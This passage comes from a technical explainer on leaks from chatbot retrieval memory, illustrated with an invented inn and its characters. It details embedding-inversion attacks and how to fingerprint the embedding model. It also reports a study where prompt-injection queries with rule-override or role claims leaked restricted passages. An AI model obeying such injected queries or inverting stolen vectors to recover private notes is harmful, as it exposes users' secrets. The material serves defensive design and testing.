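5. **Repeat.** The program continues until the similarity stops improving or it reaches a limit.

The correcting model C works from four inputs:

x_{t+1} = C(v, E(x_t), v − E(x_t), x_t)

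Here v is the stolen vector, x_t is the current draft and E(x_t) is its embedding. The difference v − E(x_t) gives the direction in which the draft's embedding has to move, and C learned in training which wording changes produce such moves.

Suppose the thief has only the vector of Bob's note, (0.96, 0.28). The drafts might develop like this, with invented numbers:

| Draft | Its vector | Similarity to the stolen vector |
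|---|---|---|
| A guest at the inn has a secret | (0.60, 0.80) | 0.800 |
| Bob, a guest at the inn, hides his name | (0.80, 0.60) | 0.936 |
| Bob's real name is Robert Hale and he lives in central Porto | (0.936, 0.352) | 0.997 |
| Bob's real name is Robert Hale and he lives in central Lisbon | (0.96, 0.28) | 1.000 |

A real vector has hundreds or thousands of numbers, so far fewer wrong sentences have vectors that point in nearly the same direction as the stolen one. Still, a draft can score very highly and have the city wrong. A thief who stops at the third draft has the right name, Bob, but the wrong city, Porto.

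### Exact recovery from commercial embeddings

Elaasar and Lopes trained this attack on 8.8 million short web passages for each of three embedding models. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small and Mistral's mistral-embed are commercial, while GTR-base is an older model that anyone can download. They then tried to recover 800 texts of each kind, each 60 to 80 characters long, with at most five corrections per text. The table gives the share recovered exactly, ignoring capitalization and surrounding spaces.

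| Kind of text | GTR-base | mistral-embed | text-embedding-3-small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health-related instructions | 14.8% | 31.6% | 47.4% |
| General instructions | 11.1% | 18.5% | 24.5% |
| Paraphrased general instructions | 8.1% | 12.6% | 19.8% |
| Wikipedia passages | 9.0% | 9.9% | 14.4% |
| Short pieces of code | 6.0% | 7.0% | 9.8% |

The health texts were chatbot requests containing words such as "symptom" or "doctor", not patient records. Many may follow the same pattern, such as "What are the symptoms of…", and a language model can complete a familiar pattern with little help from the embedding. Elaasar and Lopes did not run the attack without the real embedding, so it is unclear how much of the 47.4% came from such guessing. They also trained each attack only once, which makes small differences between the models unreliable.

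Inexact recoveries can be harmful too. For every model, the text recovered from ordinary prose averaged at least 87 out of 100 for similarity in meaning. But the Porto draft would also score highly on that measure. Elaasar and Lopes did not count how often the attack recovered names, numbers or other sensitive details, which is what Bob would want to know.

The attack does not take much compute. Training an attack model for OpenAI's embeddings took about 62 hours on five graphics cards, and the attacker can then use it on any vector from the same embedding model.

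### Longer lore entries

Bob's note in the example has 61 characters, which is within the tested range. A memory program that saves one short fact at a time produces many notes of this size. An ordinary lorebook entry about the inn may have several hundred characters, and the study doesn't show how much of it a thief could recover.

Exact recovery probably becomes less likely as a text gets longer. A given embedding model produces the same number of values for one sentence as for five paragraphs, so those values have to represent more details when the text is longer. A longer text also has more words to get wrong, and one wrong word spoils an exact match. But a thief may not need an exact match. A recovered entry with every adjective wrong still reveals the smuggling if it mentions Mira, the brandy and the cellar.

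The strength of the attack also matters. In their best setting, Morris and colleagues exactly recovered 92% of texts that were 32 tokens long, roughly 25 words. In *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases*, Feng, Ma and colleagues (2026) also ran vec2text on GTR embeddings of 32-token texts. The text they recovered from Wikipedia passages in the Natural Questions store had a ROUGE-L score of 0.93, while Elaasar and Lopes got 0.42 on shorter Wikipedia passages.

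Training is a likely reason for the difference. Feng and colleagues used an attack that Morris and colleagues had trained on texts of exactly this length, some of them from the same collection. Elaasar and Lopes trained theirs on passages of up to 128 tokens from a different source. An attacker trying to recover lore could probably do better than either by training on thousands of public character cards, whose entries have the right length and style, but nobody has published a test of this.

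### Attacks that need fewer known pairs

Training Vec2text requires a large set of texts paired with their vectors. An attacker who can query the embedding model can build that set from public text, but this takes many queries. *Embedding Inference Attack* (Raelijohn, Gambs and Rajotte, 2026) compares Vec2text with later attacks that need less data.

| Attack | Access to the embedding model | Leaked material, besides the target vector | Training in advance |
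|---|---|---|---|
| vec2text (2023) | Yes | A large set of texts with their vectors | Yes |
| TEIA (2024) | No | A small set of texts with their vectors | Yes |
| ALGEN (2025) | Yes | A small number of vectors | Yes, on public text |
| ZSInvert (2025) | Yes | None | No |
| Zero2Text (2026) | Yes | None | No |

ALGEN reduces the need for leaked data by splitting the work. The attacker first trains a model to write text from the vectors of an embedding model they run themselves, which requires no stolen data. They then learn a matrix W that converts the victim's vectors into their own system:

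a ≈ Wv

where v is a vector from the victim's model and a is the matching vector from the attacker's. Learning one matrix takes far fewer examples than training a whole model for each victim.

Zero2Text learns a similar conversion during the attack. A language model proposes sentences, and the program gets their vectors from the victim's embedding model. Each result improves the conversion, which helps the program choose better sentences. ZSInvert also uses a language model to write candidate texts and repeatedly revise them so that their vectors become more similar to the stolen one.

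These attacks let people who could not train vec2text invert embeddings, but attacks with fewer requirements may also recover less of the text. TEIA needs no access to the embedding model. On a set of questions with OpenAI embeddings, it achieved a ROUGE-L score of 0.22, compared with 0.14 for an earlier attack, but the result is still a poor copy of the text.

All of these attacks except TEIA require the attacker to know which embedding model to query. The length of the vectors in stolen files can help identify it, because the three models that Elaasar and Lopes tested produce vectors of 768, 1,024 and 1,536 numbers. SillyTavern also makes the model easier to guess, because it downloads the same local model for everyone who keeps the default.

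Raelijohn and colleagues show that an outsider can identify the model without seeing any vectors, if the store contains public documents. The attacker sends a query to the real system and runs it on their own copy of the documents with each candidate model. They then compare the results:

J = |S_v ∩ S_c| / |S_v ∪ S_c|

S_v is the set of notes the victim's system returned, and S_c is the set the candidate returned. If each returns three notes and two are the same, J is 2/4, or 0.5, and the attacker can rule that candidate out. Random strings and odd instructions often separate the models better than sensible questions do. The attacker would not have Mira's private notes for this comparison, but could use lore from a public card or fan wiki.

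### What a remote embedding service receives

A company that computes embeddings for a front end receives the text itself, so it doesn't need to invert the embeddings. To index Mira's lorebook, the front end sends the company every entry, including secrets that no search has ever returned. To search the lorebook, the front end also sends the latest chat messages at each turn. The company's terms determine how long it keeps the entries and messages, but the lorebook's owner can't check whether it follows those terms.

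SillyTavern supports 13 remote embedding services. If the owner's computer computes the embeddings instead, a company running a remote language model receives only the notes that the search selects for the prompt, and the rest of the lorebook stays on the computer. With remote embeddings, the computer sends out the whole lorebook at once, possibly to a second company.

### Comparing the defences

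Feng and colleagues tested two defences on samples from ten public document collections. One adds noise to each text's vector, and the other, their own method, replaces the vector. They measured recovery with ROUGE-1, which is based on how many single words the recovered text shares with the original, where 1 is a perfect match. They measured search with NDCG, which also runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant texts rank near the top. Without a defence, the averages were 0.91 for recovery and 0.431 for search. They did not test multiplication by a secret number because they did not consider it a defence. The table also includes encryption and local embedding, which they did not test.

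| Measure | Protection | What remains exposed | Effect on search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypting the disk and backups | A stolen disk or backup is unreadable without the key | Everything within reach of the running server | None |
| Adding noise to vectors | Recovery falls to 0.40 | Some of the words | NDCG of 0.429 |
| Multiplying vectors by a secret number | None in practice | As much as with no defence | None |
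| Storing vectors of questions about the text | Recovery falls to 0.27 | Whatever the questions mention | NDCG of 0.415 |
| Computing embeddings locally | The embedding company receives nothing | All files on the owner's computer | Depends on the local model |

Encryption protects best against simple theft, but it would not have stopped the DNS rebinding attack. SillyTavern would have read the chats from the encrypted disk and sent them to the attacker's script, just as it does for Alice. Encrypting each note separately would have helped against the path traversal if the key was not in the same folder. An ordinary search needs readable vectors, so the program has to decrypt them in memory first. Some methods can search encrypted vectors directly, but they take much more computation.

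Noise is a small random number added to each number in the vector. Feng and colleagues used a typical size of 0.01. Over the 768 numbers of a GTR vector, independent noise of that size has a total length of about 0.01 × √768, or 0.28, compared with 1 for the vector itself. The noisy vector still has a similarity of about 0.96 to the original, which is close enough for a search to find the right note but apparently too far off for vec2text to recover the right words. More noise would hide more of the text and eventually ruin the search.

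Multiplying every vector by the same secret number c fails because the attacker can divide each vector by its length:

cv / ‖cv‖ = v / ‖v‖

for any positive c. A secret rotation of all the vectors would be harder to undo and would leave every cosine similarity unchanged, so searches would work as before. But a rotation is also a matrix, and ALGEN is designed to learn a matrix from a few examples. If Mira's store contains entries from a public card, an attacker who could match some of them to their vectors would have those examples. Feng and colleagues did not test rotations.

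Their own defence, SHAQ, stores no vector of the note itself. A language model writes questions that the note could answer, the program picks ten varied ones, and the database stores only their vectors, in random order. A separate table links each vector to its note. A thief who inverts one vector recovers a question, such as "What is hidden in the cellar?", but not the answer.

The questions can still reveal secrets. Together, the ten questions contained 48% to 80% of the words in the original text, depending on the collection. The question "Where does Robert Hale live?" alone would reveal Bob's surname. When the attacker knew about the defence and combined several vectors, recovery rose from 0.27 to 0.34, not far below the figure for noise. SHAQ also makes the vector database ten times larger, and it protects nothing if the notes and the linking table are on the same stolen disk.

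Noise and SHAQ are therefore mainly useful to a service that rents a vector database from another company but does not share the text with that company. If Alice runs SillyTavern at home, she would gain more from encrypting her disk, setting a server password and switching on the domain check. She could also compute embeddings locally to avoid sending her notes to the embedding company, though changing the model may make her search results better or worse.

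## Access controls and separate indexes for users, characters and chats

At Mira's inn, Bob's note leaks into Alice's prompt because it matches her question best. Encrypting the disk would not prevent this. The similarity score depends only on the text of the question and the note, so it would be 0.96 no matter who owned the note, if anyone.

Arceo and Narsing (2026), in *Securing the Agent*, call this the relevance-authorization gap. They describe a safe search as one that returns only

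{d ∈ D : relevance(q, d) > θ and P(u, d) = permit}

where D is the store, q the query, θ a relevance threshold, u the user and P the policy on what each user may read. An ordinary vector search applies only the first condition, so the program around it has to apply the second.

### Searches with and without a permission check

Arceo and Narsing built a system shared by three invented departments (finance, engineering and legal), each with 100 documents on partly overlapping subjects. They ran 300 probes in which a user from one department asked for another department's material. Adding a permission check reduced the share of probes that returned at least one forbidden passage from 98–100% to zero.

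The first figure is less surprising than it sounds, because a working search with no permission check should find engineering documents when someone from finance asks for them. The test therefore measures deliberate snooping. Innocent questions would presumably expose restricted documents less often, although Alice's question about the inn still retrieved Bob's note.

The researchers also sent 90 queries containing prompt injections, such as orders to ignore the rules or claims to hold another role. Without a permission check, 62% or 80% of these queries caused a leak, depending on how the system ran the search. With the check, again none did. The check runs outside the model and uses only the user's account and the note's permissions, so the wording of a query has no effect on it. It added about 19 milliseconds to a search, while a reply took several seconds.

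This protection works only if the server identifies the user correctly and the program records each note's true owner when saving it. The single sign-on flaw in older versions of SillyTavern, which let people log in under any name, would have defeated even a perfect permission check. If a note has no recorded owner, the safe default is to let nobody read it.

### Filtering before or after the search

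Post-filtering removes forbidden notes after the search has picked its top k from the whole store, while pre-filtering removes them before the search.

For Mira, the permission to check is whether a note may enter the prompt while she talks to Alice. Bob's details may not, while Mira's smuggling, which she has to conceal, may. With the same question as before and k = 2, the two methods give these results:

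| Note | Similarity | Allowed in Alice's prompt? | Post-filtering | Pre-filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N3: Bob's real name and city | 0.96 | No | Found, then removed | Left out of the search |
| N1: The sealed door in the cellar | 0.80 | Yes | Returned | Returned |
| N2: Mira's smuggling | 0.60 | Yes | Not found | Returned |
| N4: The harbour tax | 0.00 | Yes | Not found | Not found |

Both methods keep Bob's note from Alice. Post-filtering leaves her with one note, because Bob's took up one of the two places before the program removed it. Pre-filtering fills both places, but the second note is Mira's secret about the smuggling, and keeping it from Alice then depends on the model not revealing it. An author can avoid that risk by excluding the smuggling note from ordinary conversations. Pre-filtering would then return only the note about the sealed door, because the one about the harbour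 tax scores below the threshold of 0.25.

Post-filtering gets worse as the permitted share of the store shrinks. Suppose Alice may read a share s of the notes, and permission has nothing to do with relevance. Each of the top k results then has a probability s of being permitted, so the average number left is

k × s

With k = 3 and s = 0.25, Alice gets 0.75 notes on average. The chance that she gets none is (1 − s)^k, or 42%. If 1,000 players each keep the same number of private notes in one pool, s is 0.001, and the program has to fetch about 3,000 candidates to keep three.

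Whether a user is allowed to see a note is usually related to how relevant the note is to their question. Questions about Alice's own past probably match her own notes best, which helps retrieval, but questions about an inn that every player visits match everyone's notes.

Arceo and Narsing tested a search that fetched five times as many passages as it needed and then filtered them. With 100 passages in the store, it found everything it should have. With 1,000 it found 10%, and with 50,000 it found 0.2%. It leaked nothing at any size. Databases that applied the filter during the search still found everything.

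Post-filtering would also let Bob sabotage Mira's memory. He could fill the top k for Alice's question with notes that only he may read, and the filter would then remove them all, leaving Mira with no results. He would not need permission to write anything that Alice can read. Nobody appears to have tested this, but it follows from running the filter after the search.

### Rules inside the database

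A filter in the program's own code works only if every search includes it, and a programmer who adds a "remind me what happened" button might forget to include it. In *Beyond Similarity Search*, Budigi and Sirigiri (2026) simulated such bugs over 1,000 queries. Filtering in the program leaked on 0.2% of them, while filtering inside PostgreSQL, a widely used database, leaked on none. The 0.2% depends on the bugs they chose to simulate, so it doesn't show how often real programs leak.

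The sample database query still relies on a permission condition written into the query itself, which a programmer could leave out. A row-level rule avoids this because the database stores it with the table and applies it to every query. A new button in the program would then get only the rows its user may see. The rule can still fail if it is wrong, or if the program connects through an administrator's account that the rule does not cover.

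A database with a row-level rule may apply it only after the vector search, rather than pre-filtering. Large vector stores avoid comparing a query with every note by using an approximate index, often a graph called HNSW that links similar vectors. The search moves from one vector to its neighbours and stops when it has enough good candidates. *HoneyBee* (Zhong, Lentz and colleagues, 2025) treats PostgreSQL's row-level security as post-filtering on such an index, because the search finds candidates first and the database then drops the forbidden ones. The rule keeps Bob's note from Alice, but she may get too few results or wait longer while the search continues.

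### Separate indexes and their storage cost

A service can instead build an index for each group of readers, containing only what that group may read. The search then needs no filter and wastes no effort on forbidden notes, but a note that five groups may read needs five copies. A role is a set of permissions that several users hold, such as "doctor" or "moderator". In tests by Zhong and colleagues, giving each role its own index took 27 times the storage of a single shared index. Dividing the store by user could multiply storage by more than 50 again while making searches less than twice as fast.

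HoneyBee balances search speed against storage by dividing the store into partitions that may overlap and copying some documents into more than one. The owner sets a storage limit and a minimum recall, which is the share of the correct results that a search must find. A planning program looks for the division with the shortest average search time within those limits. A table directs each user to a set of partitions that covers everything they may read, and a filter removes any forbidden documents in those partitions. Searches ran up to six times faster than with row-level security, and the store used 1.4 times as much space.

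Han, Chakraborty and Mehrotra (2026), in *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing*, start from smaller pieces. They first group notes that have exactly the same permitted readers. Their program then copies a group into another index where this saves the most search time for the extra storage, or merges two groups, which takes no extra storage but mixes permissions. An index is "pure" for a role if the role may read everything in it. In an impure index, the search has to examine more candidates by a factor of

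λ = ⌈notes in the index / permitted notes in the index⌉

This is 1/s from the earlier arithmetic, rounded up. The program searches pure indexes first. It extends the search of an impure index only if the results so far suggest that searching further could still improve the top k.

Han and colleagues give a small illustrative example with 10,000 vectors and three roles. A single index stores 10,000 vectors, selective copying stores 12,000, and one index per role stores 15,000. In tests on three datasets, the faster-to-build version of their method answered queries 8 to 33 times faster than HoneyBee. This version planned how to divide a million vectors in under four seconds, while the more exhaustive version took one to 22 minutes. They also found that a single index with post-filtering is more efficient when a user may read most of the store.

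A single character rarely needs any of this. Han and colleagues found that for small groups of notes, comparing the query with every vector is faster than using an HNSW index. With forty notes, the program can exclude the ones Alice isn't allowed to use and compare her question with the rest.

A companion service with millions of users does need to plan, but its data divides more easily than a company's because most memories have only one permitted reader. Shared lore is the main source of duplication. Copying 1,000 lore entries into a separate index for each of 10,000 players would create ten million copies. The service can store the lore once and search it alongside the player's own notes:

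| Partition | Example | Searched when Alice talks to Mira? |
|---|---|---|
| Public lore | The sealed door, the harbour tax | Yes |
| Mira's own knowledge | Her smuggling | Yes |
| Alice with Mira | Alice's room at the inn | Yes |
| Bob with Mira | Bob's real name and city | No |
| Alice with the harbour master | A complaint about the tax | No |

The program searches the three permitted partitions, ranks the combined results by score and keeps the best k. It never opens Bob's partition, so his note can't enter the prompt, whatever the question or score. This arrangement restricts only reading, so the service needs separate rules on who may write to each partition. Otherwise, Bob could still put false notes in the public lore.

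### A different vector space for each owner

If a faulty program opens the wrong partition, an ordinary query still works there. Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Trans-RAG*, try to prevent this by giving each organisation a secret key that scrambles its vectors. The program uses the key to reorder the numbers in each vector, add a little noise, distort the values slightly and rotate the result. It scrambles each query in the same way before searching.

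Scrambling the vectors reduced search quality by 3.5% on average when the correct key was used. With another organisation's key, the NDCG score fell from 0.407 to 0.037, about what random results would give. Scrambling added roughly 70–110 milliseconds per query for vectors of 768 or 1,024 numbers.

Random results can still leak notes from a small store. If a search with the wrong key returns three of Mira's forty notes, one of them could be Bob's by chance. A minimum similarity score would stop most such results, since 99.81% of vector pairs from different organisations had a similarity below 0.1. Liu and colleagues also assume that every organisation follows the rules and has no access to the others' keys. The method might suit several game studios that share a search system but keep their lore separate, but it adds little for a service that holds all the keys.

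### What SillyTavern's scopes separate

In SillyTavern, a lorebook can be global or belong to a character, a chat or a persona, which is the role the user plays. Documents can be global or belong to a character or a chat.

| Scope | When SillyTavern can use the notes | What it does not separate |
|---|---|---|
| Global | In every chat | Characters, personas or chats |
| Character | When that character replies, including in groups | Different chats with that character |
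| Persona (lorebooks only) | When the user has selected that persona | Different characters or chats |
| Chat | In that chat | Characters in the same chat |

These scopes help a user like Alice keep two stories with Mira separate. If she attaches each plot to its own chat, the pirates in one story will not appear in the other. But all the scopes belong to the same account, and its owner can open, edit or move any of the notes. The scopes select notes that are useful in a conversation and do not restrict who can read them. The same is true of the character filter on a lorebook entry and the marker that allows vector matching.

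A hosted service that copied this design would have to stop users from bypassing it. Suppose it kept Bob's private notes in a lorebook for the persona "Bob". If the service looked up lorebooks by persona name, Alice could create a persona called Bob and receive his notes. The server has to choose the partition based on the logged-in account and ignore any name, character or partition that the user's program sends.

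In tests by Arceo and Narsing, leaks also fell to zero when the user's own program ran the cycle of searches and model calls, as long as it called the checked search. If the server offered an unchecked search, a modified program could call that instead and the leaks would return. Moving the whole cycle to the server prevented this but added about three seconds to each reply. A character service could keep the search and prompt assembly on the server and leave the display and other harmless features on the player's device.

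SillyTavern's separate accounts do not provide this kind of control. Each account has its own data folder, and the *1.12.0 Migration Guide* describes the accounts as "fully isolated" instances. But according to the manual for multi-user mode, ordinary users have the same features as administrators except for the administration panel, and finer permissions are still to come. To let Bob talk to Mira, the owner has to copy her card into Bob's account, where he can open the lorebook and read about the smuggling.

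### Partitions within one user's memories

Checking a user's permissions doesn't separate notes that all belong to that user. Alice may use one account both to discuss her health with a companion and to play a guest at Mira's inn. She is entitled to read the notes from both chats, but she probably doesn't want Mira to mention her diagnosis.

*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how often assistants bring up memories in the wrong context. Each of 18 models received a list of 4 to 16 saved facts about a user, followed by a question for which some of the facts were irrelevant. Across 200 cases, the median failure rate was 53%. GPT-5.2 had the lowest rate, at 4%, and the reasoning version of Qwen3-235B had the highest, at 91%.

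These rates overstate how often the problem would occur in ordinary use, because the researchers searched for combinations of memories and questions that cause failures and counted a case as failed if any of three replies was bad. Newer models have replaced most of those they tested. None of the cases involved role-play, where a character who is supposed to bring up the past might do worse.

A stricter search is a poor remedy for irrelevant memories. When Pulipaka and colleagues raised the similarity threshold from 0 to 0.6, failures from irrelevant memories fell from 50% to zero, but the share of cases in which the model failed to make full use of a helpful memory rose from 20% to 97%. Having a second model choose the memories changed both rates less, reducing failures from irrelevant memories from 50% to 31% and raising failures to make full use of helpful ones from 19% to 27%.

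These results support partitioning notes by character or subject, though the study did not test this. A partition would keep notes about Alice's health out of Mira's prompt, however closely they matched the conversation, and the search could then use a low similarity threshold for the remaining notes. The rule is also simple enough to explain to Alice, who could not predict the effect of a threshold.

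With separate indexes, one character doesn't know what the user has told another. If Alice tells her companion that her father has died, another character, Mira, may cheerfully ask how he is. A service could reduce this problem with a small shared partition for facts that Alice wants every character to know, such as her name or subjects to avoid. If the program decides what goes in it, it will sometimes share too much, and if Alice decides, she has another list to maintain. Some users also want a single companion who remembers everything, and separating subjects would spoil the product for them.

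### Caches and group chats

A server that reuses old search results may skip its own permission check. Suppose it caches results and labels each set only with the question. Bob asks what is hidden at the inn, and the search returns his own note. An hour later Alice asks the same question and gets Bob's results without a new permission check. The label therefore has to include both the user and the question, and the server has to discard the results when permissions change. Users can still share a cache for searches that cover only public lore.

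Chat history can also expose a note after a user loses permission to see it. If Bob lets Alice see a note and later withdraws permission, the note may still be in their chat history, which the program sends to the model at every turn. Arceo and Narsing recommend storing each customer's conversations separately and checking permissions again at each turn. Their leak figures all come from searches, so they do not show how often caches or old messages leak.

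Group chats need a stricter rule than private ones. A person with several roles may read everything that any of those roles may read. In a group, everyone sees Mira's reply, so a note should enter the prompt only if every person present may read what it might reveal:

allowed(chat) = allowed(Alice) ∩ allowed(Bob) ∩ …

While Alice is in the room, Mira therefore loses access to Bob's real name, even when she is speaking to him. This may seem odd to Bob, but any other rule relies on the model not to reveal his name to Alice. If Alice joins late, the chat history may already contain his name, in which case the program has to hide the earlier messages from both Alice and the model, or start a new chat.

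A SillyTavern group has one user and several characters, so the notes at risk are the characters' secrets. According to SillyTavern's manual, all the characters in a group always share the chat history. By default, the prompt includes only the speaking character's card. Another setting joins the members' cards, so a secret in the harbour master's card would enter Mira's prompt. Documents attached to the chat are also available to every character. Keeping one character's secrets from another therefore also requires a record of what each character perceived.

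### Deleting every copy

When a user deletes a note, the service has to find and delete everything it made from that note, including vectors, summaries and cached results. SillyTavern leaves part of this to the user. Its "Purge Vectors" button for chats clears only the current chat's vectors, and the manual warns that an identical button elsewhere clears the vectors for documents instead. *Smart Context*, the manual for an older SillyTavern memory extension, suggests clearing the database if it contains messages the user has since deleted or edited, so deleting a message evidently did not always remove it from the database.

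Keeping the text and its vector in the same database row makes this easier, because one operation removes both. When Budigi and Sirigiri kept them in separate tables, the second update came an average of 3.54 milliseconds after the first. The delay itself hardly matters, but the second update could fail without anyone noticing, which is the greater danger. Summaries still need a separate record of their sources, as they do after a poisoning attack.

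Users of commercial services can't inspect any of this, but they can ask the assistant what it remembers. In *FORGETMENOT*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) did so with ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and the companion app Replika. They invented two people with about 83 personal details each and revealed these in conversations. Then they deleted all chats and saved memories, waited 48 hours and asked again. The table shows how often the replies still contained the right detail.

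| Service | Direct questions, after ordinary chats | Average of all four tests |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 26.7% | 17.8% |
| Replika | 13.4% | 15.4% |
| Copilot | 23.8% | 10.4% |
| Gemini | 0.0% | 3.7% |
| Claude | 0.6% | 2.1% |

The other tests used indirect questions, or conversations where the user had pasted in text with phrases such as "remember this". Replika, the closest of the five to a role-play character, still disclosed mental-health details about 69% of the time after ordinary chats and a full deletion.

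Some correct answers may have been lucky guesses, since questions about alcohol use or relationship status have few possible answers. ChatGPT also recalled a history of ulcerative colitis, which is less likely to have been a guess. The study covered only free accounts in June and July 2026, and the services may have changed since.

An empty memory page is also weak evidence that a service no longer holds information about a user. Before the full deletion, Jarin and colleagues compared the memories each service displayed with what it disclosed when asked specific questions. The answers revealed more, by an average of 21 percentage points. Gemini and Copilot displayed no memories after the ordinary chats, yet both could recall personal details.

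### Testing the permissions

The owner of a character service can use the same technique to look for leaks between accounts. The owner plants a unique invented fact in Bob's notes, such as the name of a boat, then logs in as Alice and asks about boats. The owner should then search both the finished prompt and Mira's reply for the name. If the name is in the prompt, the permission check has failed even if Mira's reply omits it, and a later reply may include it.

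Arceo and Narsing tested their access rules on 48 cases with known right answers, and the system decided all of them correctly. A similar list for Mira might include:

- Alice asks for Bob's note in a private chat, and then in a group with him.
- Alice repeats a question that Bob has just asked.
- Bob withdraws permission in the middle of a chat.
- Bob deletes a note that the program has already summarised.
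- A note has no recorded owner.
- Alice's program requests Bob's partition by name.

Running many random queries is a poor substitute for such a list. If a bug leaks on 0.2% of queries, the rate in Budigi and Sirigiri's simulation, 300 random queries would miss it about 55% of the time. The list also needs cases that should succeed, such as Bob asking for his own note, because a search that always returned nothing would pass every leak test.
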